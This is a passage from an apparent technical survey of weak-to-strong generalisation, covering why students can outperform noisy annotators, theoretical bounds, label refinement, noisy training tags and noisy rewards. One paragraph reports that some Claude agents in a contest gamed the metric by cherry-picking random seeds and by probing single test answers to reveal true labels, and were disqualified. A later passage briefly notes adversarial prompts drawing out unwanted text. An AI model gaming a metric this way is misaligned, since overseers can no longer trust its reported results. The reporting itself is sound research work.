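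The student models in the 2023 study may also have known many of the answers already. Burns and colleagues found that their largest models did about as well on many language tasks with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning. They acknowledge that the pretraining text probably contained similar questions. To check whether students could improve without this advantage, they used AlexNet, an early image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%, to label photographs for a classifier built on DINO, a model trained on images without labels. The student reached 64.2%, and training on true labels gave 74.9%, so the PGR was 0.42. DINO had never seen the names of the classes, so the student's lead over AlexNet must have come from better features and not from answers it had learned earlier.

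Uzunoğlu and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap by filtering the labels. They trained a small network to estimate whether each answer was right from the annotator's internal state at the end of the answer. They trained this network on a different set of questions with true labels, then kept the examples it rated most likely to be right. With filtered labels, OLMo2-13B reached 80.9%, within half a point of its score with true labels. In the multiple-choice experiments, about 98% of the labels kept from Qwen3-0.6B were correct, so the students trained on few errors. Burns and colleagues used a simpler filter, keeping only the labels about which the annotator was most confident. This helped when the annotator was around 60% accurate but not when it was 70% to 80% accurate.

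### Fairness, robustness and privacy

A student that is more accurate than its annotator need not be better in other respects. Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested whether four other properties improve along with accuracy. As a 2025 version of the paper explains, they used the Pythia family of language models and a separate dataset for each property:

- *Fairness*, meaning that the model gives the favourable prediction equally often to different groups of people. A penalty discourages predictions that vary with group membership.
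- *Adversarial robustness*, or resistance to small changes in the text that an attacker has designed to mislead the model. Training includes such altered texts.
- *Robustness to unfamiliar text*, such as the same content in another style. Training adds random noise to the numbers that represent each word.
- *Privacy*, meaning that the model reveals little about individual training examples. Training limits the influence of each example and adds noise to the updates.

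With ordinary training of both models, the student improved little on the annotator in fairness, privacy or either kind of robustness. When Sun and colleagues applied an intervention for each property to both models, the student improved significantly on the annotator in fairness and both kinds of robustness, but not in privacy, possibly because large models tend to memorise more of their training text. The annotator's labels alone may therefore not be enough to produce a fair or robust student.

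Ordinary training can also leave the student less accurate than its annotators when the inputs are of an unfamiliar kind. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that this happened often. They got better results by using several annotators and learning during training how much weight to give each one.

### Who supplies the test labels

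Whether a student has outperformed its annotator depends on the labels used to judge them. In the CheXpert comparison, Smit and colleagues treated one radiologist's labels as the truth, and a second radiologist scored only 0.805 against them. The student's lead of 0.012 over the annotator is small compared with the disagreement between the radiologists, and the lead might have been different if Smit and colleagues had used the second radiologist's labels instead.

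Labels that researchers treat as true can be worse than the student's answers. In the chess experiments of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the student, Qwen3-14B, solved 44.1% of the test puzzles after training on filtered labels from a model that solved only 6.9%. Training on the dataset's own solutions gave 39.9%. The chess program Stockfish rated many of the moves that the filter trusted but the dataset marked as wrong as stronger than the dataset's solutions, and about two thirds led to checkmate. Replacing these moves with the dataset's solutions lowered the student's score only slightly, to 43.6%, so most of its advantage over training on the dataset's solutions must have come from which puzzles the filter selected. The test counts only the dataset's solution as correct, so it may understate how well the student plays.

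Repeated use of the test labels can inflate a result. The Claude agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR each time. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the run with the highest PGR. Others changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the true label. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, but Wen and colleagues still recommend testing the agents' methods on new datasets.

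EleutherAI points out that a developer can't confirm that a student outperforms its annotator without test labels more reliable than the annotator's. To find out which is more accurate, the developer needs these labels only for examples where the two disagree, because where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. McDermott and colleagues could therefore compare two systems on more than 400,000 labels using about 500 judgements from one clinician. Those judgements show which system is more accurate, but not how often both are wrong.

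## Explanations of why a model can outperform its annotator

Training pushes a student to agree with its annotator, so one might expect a large student with plenty of data to copy every mistake. Most explanations of why students often do better share one argument:

1. The student already has a simple way to represent the true distinction, such as the one between praise and criticism.
2. The annotator's errors are complicated in the student's representation.
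3. Training ends, or something else restricts it, before the student fits those errors.
4. The student therefore ends up closer to the truth than its labels are.

### How well the premises hold

Pretraining seems to make the true distinction easier to learn. It gave RoBERTa an early preference for true labels over those from keyword rules, which versions with far less pretraining lacked. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) found a similar effect in small artificial networks. The annotator had two layers and the student eight, and both learned their features from practice tasks. The student outperformed the annotator with ten practice tasks of 2,000 examples each, but did worse with five tasks of 250 examples each, because the larger network had learned poorer features from so little data.

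*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats pretraining as the starting point that lets a student recover the truth from noisy labels. But it also lists four theoretical papers in which a student without pretraining outperforms its annotator because of its architecture or the way it trains.

How complicated the annotator's errors are depends on the student. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives the example of a program that labels film reviews by looking for the words "incredible" and "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy this program exactly by giving weight only to those two words. A student that works from sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, can't easily separate the two words from the meaning of the surrounding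 text.

The premise about training is the least strict. Stopping training at the best moment helped the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments, but many outperformed their annotators without it. Penalizing large weights, freezing layers or using few labels can also keep a student from fitting the annotator's errors.

### Correcting errors and filling gaps

Suppose the keyword program labels the review "An incredible cast can't save this film" positive, but correctly labels a paraphrase, "A great cast can't save this horrible film", negative. A student that gives paraphrases the same label can't match both. If most paraphrases of the mislabelled reviews have correct labels, the student will match more of the program's labels by classifying these reviews correctly than by reproducing the errors. It will also correctly classify "A great cast can't save this film", on which the program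 abstains.

Lang and colleagues turn this reasoning into bounds on the student's error. They call the first effect *pseudolabel correction* and the second *coverage expansion*. The bound for correction depends on how well the correctly labelled texts of a class connect to the mislabelled ones. A number c measures this: any large group that makes up a share p of the correctly labelled texts must have neighbours among at least a share c × p of the mislabelled ones. If the annotator mislabels a share α of the class, with α below one half, and the student always treats neighbours alike, then

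student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

If an annotator is wrong 20% of the time and a student disagrees with it 20% of the time, the student's error could be as high as 40% when c is 0, because every disagreement might be a new mistake. When c is 1, the student's error is at most 10%. The bound has another term for students that treat most, but not all, neighbours alike. An earlier bound for keyword rules was too loose to explain any correction. For an annotator that is wrong on 10% of the texts it labels, it guaranteed only that the student's error on those texts would be at most 36%.

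Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews. The annotator labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurred more often, and abstained on ties. The student was a linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings. Lang and colleagues used language models to generate paraphrases as neighbours, and estimated c from these. The student's errors below are the worst of five training runs.

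| True class | Annotator's error | Estimated c | Student's error where the annotator gave a label | Student's error where it abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 35% | 29% |

The student extended the rule to unlabelled reviews of both classes but corrected it only on negative ones. The theory predicted this, with bounds of 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones. This is encouraging, but it comes from one rule and one dataset, and computing c exactly is intractable.

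Which texts count as neighbours is the hardest part to check in general. If a student represents double negatives as a separate kind of text, it may no longer place "not a bad film" close to "a good film". A keyword program that mislabels all double negatives then leaves them with few correctly labelled neighbours, so the student has no basis for correcting the errors.

### The misfit inequality

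Charikar and colleagues relate the student's gain to its *misfit*, the average squared difference between its predictions and the annotator's labels. They consider tasks with numerical answers and squared-error loss. Their main theorem assumes that the set of possible students contains the truth and is *convex*, meaning that any mixture of two possible students is also a possible student. The linear functions of a frozen model's features form a convex set.

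Think of each set of predictions as a point, with one coordinate per input. Let t be the truth, a the annotator and s the student. Training selects the possible student closest to a. Expanding the squared distance from the annotator to the truth gives

|a − t|² = |a − s|² + |s − t|² + 2(a − s)·(s − t)

Because the set is convex, every point on the line from s to t is also a possible student. None of them is closer to a than s is, so a small step from s towards t can't reduce the distance to a. The angle at s between the directions to a and t is therefore at least 90 degrees, which makes the last term zero or positive. Dropping it leaves

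student's error ≤ annotator's error − misfit

Suppose there are two inputs whose true values are (0, 0). The annotator predicts (0.3, 0.4), and the student can only represent points on the horizontal axis, so it learns the closest one, (0.3, 0). Measured by the sum of squared differences, the annotator's error is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, the misfit between student and annotator is 0.16, and the student's error is 0.09. The student keeps the annotator's error of 0.3 on the first input but not its error of 0.4 on the second. The student can also do better than the inequality requires. If its set stopped at (0.2, 0), its error would be 0.04, while the inequality only guarantees an error of at most 0.08.

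The guarantee fails when the truth lies outside the student's set. Move the truth to (0, 0.5) and leave everything else in place. The annotator's error is now 0.10 and the student's is 0.34, so the misfit of 0.16 came from the student dropping something that was nearly right. Rearranging the formula of Li and Cai for the student's error covers this case, provided the student's set is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent:

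student's gain = the part of the annotator's error that the student can't represent − the student's error with true labels

Here the annotator's error is (0.3, −0.1), and the part that the student can't represent has size 0.01. With true labels the student would predict (0, 0), an error of 0.25. The gain is therefore 0.01 − 0.25 = −0.24, which matches the annotator's error of 0.10 minus the student's error of 0.34. So a student that filters out some of its annotator's errors outperforms the annotator only if its error with true labels would be smaller than the error it filters out.

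Charikar and colleagues found that the gain was almost equal to the misfit in artificial tasks and in predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility. When they made the weaker network the student instead, the misfit was equal to the loss in accuracy. A large disagreement with the annotator is therefore a good sign only if the student has the better features.

The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary classifiers, because their sets of predicted probabilities are not convex. For example, averaging a classifier whose probability rises from 0 to 1 with one that always predicts 0.5 gives a curve from 0.25 to 0.75, which no single logistic classifier can produce. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes the convexity requirement by averaging over repeated training runs. It also drops the assumption that some possible student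 matches the truth exactly. The resulting inequality has the same form but adds a remainder, which can cancel the gain.

The remainder vanishes if the student predicts the average of all the annotators that could have led to it. Different training samples produce different annotators, so a student near this average has lost the quirks of its own annotator. Xu and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large student reaches this average in one example, linear regression with a penalty on large weights. In their experiments, combining cross-entropy with its reverse, which swaps the student's and the annotator's probabilities, consistently improved students. The reverse form is less sensitive to labels the annotator is unsure about.

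### Regularisation and early stopping

A student may also outperform its annotator because it is trained with stronger regularization. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that in *ridge regression*, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, a student can compensate when its annotator was trained with too weak a penalty.

Suppose the correct weights on two features are 1 and 0, and the annotator has learned 1 and 0.5, giving it a squared error of 0.25. If the penalty shrinks both of the student's weights by a fifth, to 0.8 and 0.4, the student's error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. But if the annotator had learned 0.8 and 0.4, shrinking both weights by a fifth would raise the error from 0.20 to 0.23. Moniri and Hassani also show that a penalty that suits the task can help the student. In this example, such a penalty would shrink the second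 weight more than the first.

Early stopping works in a similar way. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies wide networks in which only the last layer is trained. The annotator's predictions are a sum of patterns, and the student learns each one at its own speed. After training for time T, it has learned a share 1 − exp(−vT) of a pattern with speed v. At T = 5, it has learned 99% of a pattern with speed 1 but only 5% of one with speed 0.01. By T = 500, it has learned 99% of the slow pattern too. If the truth consists of fast patterns and many of the annotator's errors consist of slow ones, stopping early lets the student learn most of the truth but little of those errors.

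Oliveira and Paquette measure error as a share of the truth's total variation. For simple targets, stopping training at the best time reduces the student's error to roughly the square of the annotator's, so an annotator with an error of 0.1 could train a student with an error of about 0.01. They prove that no stopping time can do better than the square. If training never stops, the student ends up matching its annotator. The gain can also be smaller when the student learns different parts of the truth at very different speeds, because no single stopping time suits them all.

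### Learning features that the annotator lacks

In the theories so far, the student's features stay fixed. Full fine-tuning also changes the features, so the student can learn to use evidence that its annotator can't.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) gives the example of recognising a dog by its face, which is easy, or by its tail, which is harder. The annotator is a linear network that can use only the easy signals, so it guesses when an image has none. The student is a two-layer network that can use both. It learns most from images that contain both signals. The annotator labels these correctly because of the face, and the student learns that the tail also indicates a dog. It can then classify images that show only a tail.

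How long to train depends on the amount of data. When data are scarce, the student can fit every label, including the wrong ones, and still classify new images almost perfectly, as long as the dataset isn't too small. It fits the wrong labels by memorising irrelevant details that don't recur. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* studies a related effect in linear models whose labels are barely better than guesses, where the student either generalises well or does no better than guessing. Oh and colleagues prove that when data are plentiful, the student corrects the annotator early in training. In their simulations, training until the student fitted every label undid nearly all of the improvement.

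Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, add pretraining to this explanation. Their student is a two-layer network that scores answers, like a reward model. Pretraining has narrowed its search for each task's feature from d dimensions to s, but has not identified the feature. The annotator is a smaller network that has learned one task well. Awano and Suzuki prove that the number of examples the student needs to find the feature is proportional to about s^1.5, regardless of d. If s is 100, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, even if d is a million.

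The student also keeps its features for other tasks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on true scores can damage those that resemble the target. But the two methods also differ in their inputs and in how the scores are processed. The student trained on the annotator's scores gets inputs from its own pretrained distribution and a transformed version of the scores, while the one trained on true scores gets general inputs and untransformed scores. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the student gets closer to the target feature than the annotator's own error allows. It therefore explains how labels from a small specialist can bring out a skill without harming others, but not how a student becomes more accurate than the specialist at that skill. Awano and Suzuki tested it only on synthetic data.

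### A student no stronger than its annotator

A student can outperform its annotator without better features, a stronger regularization penalty or early stopping. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) prove this for linear regression in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their annotator and student use the same features and training method, and the student trains until it fits the annotator's labels exactly.

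The only constraint on the student is the number of labels. With as many examples as weights, the student would recover the annotator's weights and gain nothing. With fewer examples, many sets of weights fit the labels, and training selects the one with the smallest norm. This loses some of the annotator's knowledge along with some of its noise. With too few labels the student loses too much knowledge, and with too many it inherits too much noise, but between these extremes it can outperform the annotator. Depending on the noise and on how the inputs vary, there may be one such range of dataset sizes or two separate ones.

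In a second model, the student has more features than its annotator. The scarcer of the two, labels or features, determines how much of the annotator's error the student filters out. If labels are scarcer, adding more eventually removes the student's advantage over the annotator. Zeinalpour and Najafi point out that Busbridge and colleagues observed this in language models in 2025, when a student trained on enough labels lost its lead over a much smaller annotator.

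The usual advice that more labels always help applies to random errors, but this annotator is a fixed function with fixed mistakes. More labels from it can average out the effect of which inputs the student happens to see, but they also let the student learn the annotator's mistakes more precisely.

### When fine-tuning copies the mistakes

Regularisation, early stopping and feature learning explain the student's advantage in linear models and small networks. Lang and colleagues used a linear classifier on frozen text embeddings in their test. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned full chat models in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* and reached a more pessimistic conclusion.

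One experiment fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini on pirate-style answers from small models. The answers had the right style but were often factually wrong. Falcon-7B, for example, answered that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun* (it was Paul Newman). After fine-tuning, the large models used the style but were substantially less accurate than before. GPT-3.5-Turbo also failed to improve at mathematical word problems when trained on solutions from three smaller models, and often got worse.

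Somerstep and colleagues explain this with a model in which the untrained student is a mixture of *concepts*, such as different personas. The task is to isolate one of them. The annotator uses the right concept but has a bias, a systematic error that more data won't remove. Fine-tuning fits the annotator's answers while pulling the student back towards its original behaviour with strength η. They prove that

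student's error ≥ (annotator's squared bias + η² × original student's squared bias) / (1 + η)²

plus another term that is never negative. If the two squared biases are 0.2 and 0.5, the bound is 0.2 without any pull and 0.175 at η = 1. No value of η brings it below about 0.14, however many labels the student gets. The theorem therefore rules out reaching the truth by fine-tuning on biased labels, but it leaves room for a small improvement on the annotator. If the annotator's errors are purely random, the obstacle disappears, and a student without any pull approaches the truth as the data grow.

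The misfit inequality is consistent with this result. In the model of Somerstep and colleagues, the student can represent every linear function, including the annotator's mistakes. If nothing pulls it away from the labels, it fits them exactly, so the misfit is zero and the inequality does not guarantee any gain. The optimistic theories assume that something keeps the student from fitting the mistakes, such as its features, a penalty, early stopping or a shortage of labels. The two camps disagree mainly about whether fine-tuning a language model imposes such a limit.

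Burns and colleagues judged success by comparing the student with its annotator, while Somerstep and colleagues require the student to perform better than it did before fine-tuning.

### Refining the labels

If fine-tuning doesn't keep the annotator's mistakes out of the student, another option is to remove them from the labels before training. Somerstep and colleagues assume that the untrained student's mixture of concepts already contains the correct behaviour. One could then replace the annotator's answers with the closest ones the mixture can produce.

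Suppose three numbers describe an answer: how much it sounds like a pirate, how much it sounds like an ordinary assistant, and how far it departs from the facts. The ideal is (1, 0, 0), and the annotator gives (0.9, 0, 0.4), which has a squared error of 0.17. The student's mixtures of pirate and assistant all have zero as their third number. The mixture closest to the annotator's answer is (0.95, 0.05, 0), which has a squared error of 0.005. This is the same projection as in the misfit inequality, except that it applies to the labels before training starts.

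*Label refinement* uses prompts to draw on a language model's concepts, because nobody can read them out directly. The developer puts some of the annotator's questions and answers into a prompt and adds a new question. Before any fine-tuning, the student infers the style from the examples but answers from its own knowledge. The developer then fine-tunes the student on these answers. Given the Billy the Kid question, GPT-3.5-Turbo kept the pirate style and named Paul Newman. Somerstep and colleagues prove that the risk of inferring the wrong concept falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, if the model treats the examples as independent and weighs the concepts by Bayes' rule.

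They compared refinement with stand-ins for two methods from Burns and colleagues. The first trains GPT-3.5-Turbo on the small model's answers, then trains GPT-4o-mini on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers. The second replaces the confidence loss by giving GPT-4o-mini each question twice, once with the small model's answer and once with GPT-4o-mini's own. GPT-4o scored the results out of 10 for content and style on two sets of 100 questions. The table shows the averages over four annotators.

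| Method | TruthfulQA, content | TruthfulQA, style | AlpacaEval, content | AlpacaEval, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined labels | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Training in steps | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Adding the student's own answers | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

Training in steps transferred the style along with the errors, and adding the student's own answers protected the content but weakened the style. Refinement did well on both style and content, although it transferred less of the style on AlpacaEval than training in steps. In mathematics, refined labels improved GPT-3.5-Turbo but gave GPT-4o-mini only limited gains. The persona task also suits refinement unusually well, because style and factual accuracy are separate and the student already has both, and refinement can't supply knowledge that the student lacks.

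### What refinement leaves behind

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) shows that refined labels have their own bias, because a student given a fixed number of examples in its prompt sometimes infers the wrong concept. If it recognises the pirate persona nine times out of ten, about a tenth of the refined answers will be in another style. Refining more questions in the same way doesn't change that share. The annotator's mistakes can add to the bias by making one concept look like another.

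They then construct an idealised method that does approach the truth as the data grow. It estimates the concepts from the untrained student's answers and the right proportions from the annotator's answers, then matches and combines the two estimates. The method works only if the concepts are distinguishable in the data and the annotator's flawed version of each concept resembles that concept more than any other.

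For the pirate task, Somerstep and colleagues used a simple version of the method. They sorted answers from GPT-4o-mini into clusters and fine-tuned the model on the cluster most similar to the annotator's answers. This model learned the persona without losing accuracy, whereas ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy and refinement only partly transferred the persona. But they assumed that the model's answers before fine-tuning already included the right persona as a separate group. They doubt that the method is practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

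## Noisy labels written into the training text as tags

When automatic labels are added to the training text as tags, users can later request text by tag, for example by starting a prompt with "rhymed" to get a rhyming poem.

Early tags of this kind were seldom wrong. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) took its tags from structure that came with the text, such as its web address. Programs now predict many tags. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), for example, a language model tags each paragraph for features such as topic, style and sentiment.

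### What random errors do to a tag

Take a collection of poems, half of which rhyme. A tag that is always right settles one evenly balanced yes-or-no question about each poem, so it carries 1 bit of information. If a random share ε of the tags is wrong, each tag carries only

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits. This is 0.53 bits at 10% errors, 0.28 at 20%, 0.03 at 40% and none at 50%.

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tag can lower the training loss by no more than the information it adds to the preceding text. For example, a model without tags can usually tell from a poem's first few lines whether it rhymes, so a rhyme tag helps mainly at the beginning. At a typical loss of 2.5 bits per token (a word or part of a word), a document of 1,000 tokens has a total loss of 2,500 bits. A perfect two-way tag reduces that by at most 0.04%, and a tag with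 20% random errors reduces it by about 0.01%. Training therefore puts very little pressure on the student to use an unreliable tag, and the student may largely ignore it.

Only 80% of the poems tagged "rhymed" rhyme, so even a student that has learned this distribution perfectly writes an unrhymed poem one time in five when the user asks for a rhymed one. More data with the same noise rate doesn't help. A student that partly ignores the tag fails more often, up to one time in two. Taking the student's top choice removes random errors when the label is a prediction target, but when the label is a tag, a low temperature helps only if a few early words determine whether the poem will rhyme.

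The rest of the prompt can also override a noisy tag. With 20% errors, the tag "rhymed" makes a rhyming poem four times as likely as an unrhymed one. If the prompt also contains an opening line that is ten times as common in unrhymed poems, the odds of rhyme become 4 to 10, and the ideal student continues without rhyme 71% of the time. With 1% errors, the odds would be 99 to 10, and it would continue without rhyme only 9% of the time.

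Noisy tags work better when the user wants the more common kind of text. If 5% of documents are toxic and the annotator mislabels 10% of each class, only a third of the documents tagged "toxic" are toxic, but just 0.6% of those tagged "clean" are. Asking for clean text therefore makes toxic output almost nine times rarer.

### Tags that are wrong by rule

A tag with systematic errors can be much more informative about the text than one with random errors. The keyword program that mistakes double negatives for criticism is wrong on 10% of the film reviews, but the wording of a review completely determines its tag. Each tag therefore carries 0.97 bits of information about the text, compared with 0.53 bits for a balanced tag with 10% random errors.

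The student can learn exactly what this tag detects, which doesn't quite match the tag's name. In that example, 60% of reviews are tagged "negative", and a sixth of those are praise with a double negative. A student asked for a negative review will therefore write such praise one time in six. It will always write praise when asked for a positive review, but never with a double negative. In effect, it has learned that "positive" means "praise without a double negative", and more data or a better model will only make it follow this definition more closely.

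Quality tags may take on new meanings in the same way. For *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a language model scored documents from 1 to 5 on writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, and gave each an overall score, which the developers converted into one of five tags from "low" to "high". The scoring model gave higher ratings to well-structured boilerplate, so the developers suspect that it mistook conventional code for good code. They add that the tags might still be useful if the student learns what the scores actually measure.

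### Tagging sentences as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested automatic tags throughout pretraining. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, using a different scorer for each of three goals:

- To avoid toxic text, they used Detoxify, a classifier trained mostly on short online comments.
- To avoid revealing personal information, they used Scrubadub, which combines search patterns for things like phone numbers with a model that finds names.
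- To write tidy Python code, they used pycodestyle, a program that checks code against the language's official style guide.

They put a "good" or "bad" tag before each sentence or line of code, except for a random 1% left untagged. Tagging each sentence worked much better than tagging whole documents, which makes sense given how little information one tag carries. When generating text, they started with the "good" tag and prevented the model from producing the "bad" one.

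The model trained with tags generated text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. It was also slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage, but worse at solving programming problems. Deleting low-scoring documents instead of tagging them also reduced unwanted text, but it reduced general ability more than tagging did on two of the three tasks.

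Using the tags from the start worked better than adding them later. For personal information, the final score was 0.0013 with tags throughout pretraining and 0.0018 when Korbak and colleagues introduced them halfway through. The tags didn't make the models fully resistant to hostile prompts. Over ten rounds of attacks by another language model, the prompts drew out more and more unwanted text, with no sign of levelling off. One possible reason is that a prompt in a toxic style counts as evidence against the "good" tag.

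The scorers that wrote the tags also judged the generated text, so these results don't show that tags still work when they are often wrong. If Detoxify misses insults in polite language, those sentences get the "good" tag in training, the model may write similar ones when given that tag, and the evaluation counts them as harmless. The drop in toxicity is therefore a drop in what Detoxify detects. The experiment can't show how often the scorers were wrong. It also used only one scorer per task, so it can't show how a more accurate one would have changed the results. Pycodestyle probably made the fewest errors, since it checks code against written rules, while toxicity is a matter of judgement.

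The choice of threshold probably helped too. A sentence got the "good" tag only if Detoxify gave it a toxicity score below about 0.0006, and a single detected piece of personal information was enough for a "bad" tag. Many harmless sentences must have received the "bad" tag, but relatively few of the sentences tagged "good" were harmful, and the model needed only the "good" tag when generating text.

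### Tags for quality and source in newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 uses larger models and more varied tags, often to improve general ability. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tagged educational web pages with quality scores from a small model that had learned from a larger model's ratings. Tags with three quality levels brought no gain. With about 26 levels, a student with 1.5 billion parameters needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. This fits the idea that a tag needs to be informative, since three levels can carry at most 1.6 bits and 26 levels at most 4.7. But both scales came from the same scores, so the comparison doesn't show how less accurate scores would affect the result. Of all the tags, training with web addresses, which need no guessing, gave the highest average score.

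Cui and colleagues pretrained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch and raised its average benchmark score from 43.1 to 48.7 by tagging only the mathematics and code. In a separate experiment, they continued training an existing model, which scored 46.8 without tags, 53.1 with tags on the 15% of the data that was mathematics or code, and 53.2 with tags on everything.

They suggest that tagging the rest added so little because quality scores are noisier on ordinary web text. This is plausible, but large changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the averages. Tagging everything raised the score on one mathematics benchmark from 41.2 to 68.5 and lowered it on another from 51.6 to 39.8. Web text also differs from mathematics and code in many ways besides tag accuracy.

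Li, Cai and Shen (2026), in *KoCo*, came closer to testing the annotator. They used a four-billion-parameter language model to tag web pages by source, content type and how quickly the information goes out of date. Its tags agreed with those of stronger models 82%, 83% and 76% of the time, respectively. When they replaced this annotator with a much smaller BERT classifier trained on 50,000 examples, the student did about as well. This suggests that tags don't have to come from a strong model, but the paper doesn't give the classifier's accuracy, so its tags may have been almost as good as the original ones.

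Their student learned to use the tags. On new documents, its loss was about 0.04 bits per token lower with the right tag than with a random one. That is only 1.6% of the total loss, and some of the difference comes from random tags misleading the student.

The source tag also affected the student's answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The student scored 36.6 without a tag, 40.4 with a tag for an official FAQ and 34.8 with one for personal opinions on social media. However, the test is a poor measure of knowledge. A smaller model trained on only 0.8 billion tokens scored 50.7, though it did little better than guessing on several other tests.

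Even perfect tags can have drawbacks. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on sequences of symbols from artificial grammars. Five two-way choices determined the grammar of each sequence, and the tags revealed none, one, three or all five of them. Half of the training sequences and all of the test prompts had no visible tags. The table shows how often the models completed a prompt grammatically.

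| Choices revealed in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10-symbol prompt | 50-symbol prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 82% |

The models that had relied on tags were worse at recognising the grammar from a few symbols. Noisy tags might do less harm, because the student would still have to learn from the text. Higuchi and colleagues didn't test this, since they varied how much the tags revealed and not how often the tags were wrong.

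None of these experiments from 2025 and 2026 compared tags with different known error rates. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) varied the accuracy of automatic labels, but used them to remove unwanted text from the training data. Flipping labels at random made the filter substantially worse. A stricter threshold, which catches nearly all the unwanted text but also removes more harmless text, made even poor classifiers useful. Korbak and colleagues' results with strict thresholds suggest that the same approach may help with tags. But wrongly tagged text stays in the training data, so the two methods need separate tests.

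### Learning which sources to trust

Some tags describe how reliable the text is. In *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020), each training example begins with an estimate of how much unsupported content it contains, so that a user can later ask the model for text with as little as possible. A student model can also learn what a tag implies about reliability even when the tag doesn't state it.

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) demonstrated this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. They gave famous people made-up aliases and fine-tuned the model on definitions and on separate questions with answers. Each definition began with one of two tags and linked an alias to a person, as in "xyz is Cleopatra". The questions and answers used only the alias, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". Definitions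 with one tag always matched the answers, while those with the other tag never did. Both tags were random strings, so the model could learn what they implied only from this pattern.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. The model later answered questions about these aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second round showed which definitions were right, so the model must have applied what it had already learned about the tags. The effect was small but statistically significant. It became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

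They also varied how often the tags were right, the most direct test of tag accuracy among these studies. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and learned a definition better if it was consistent with the answers about that alias. As the tags became more accurate, the model relied on them more. At 95% accuracy, it learned false definitions with the reliable tag better than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though answers in the training data contradicted the false definitions. A tag that is usually right can therefore cause a student model to learn the few false statements that carry it.

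When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. They can't explain this result, which didn't appear when they combined the two rounds of training. The datasets were artificial, with far simpler clues to reliability than ordinary text contains.

The model relied more on sources that agreed with the rest of the training data, but such sources can be wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that if a conspiracy theory or misunderstanding is widespread in the data, sources that repeat it may seem reliable. An automatic annotator that makes the same error throughout a dataset could mislead the student in the same way.

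## Noisy labels used as rewards in reinforcement learning

When noisy labels serve as rewards, the automatic annotator is a *checker* that marks the student's own answers right or wrong, and training makes the student more likely to give the answers marked right. The checker may be a program that compares the student's answer to a maths problem with an answer key, a set of tests for the student's code, or another language model.

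### From marks to training

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) or a close variant. The student writes a group of answers to each question, often 16. The checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 or 0, and the algorithm turns the reward into an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

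If the checker marks 4 of 16 answers right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Those 4 answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the other 12 have −0.58. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. If all 16 get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the question.

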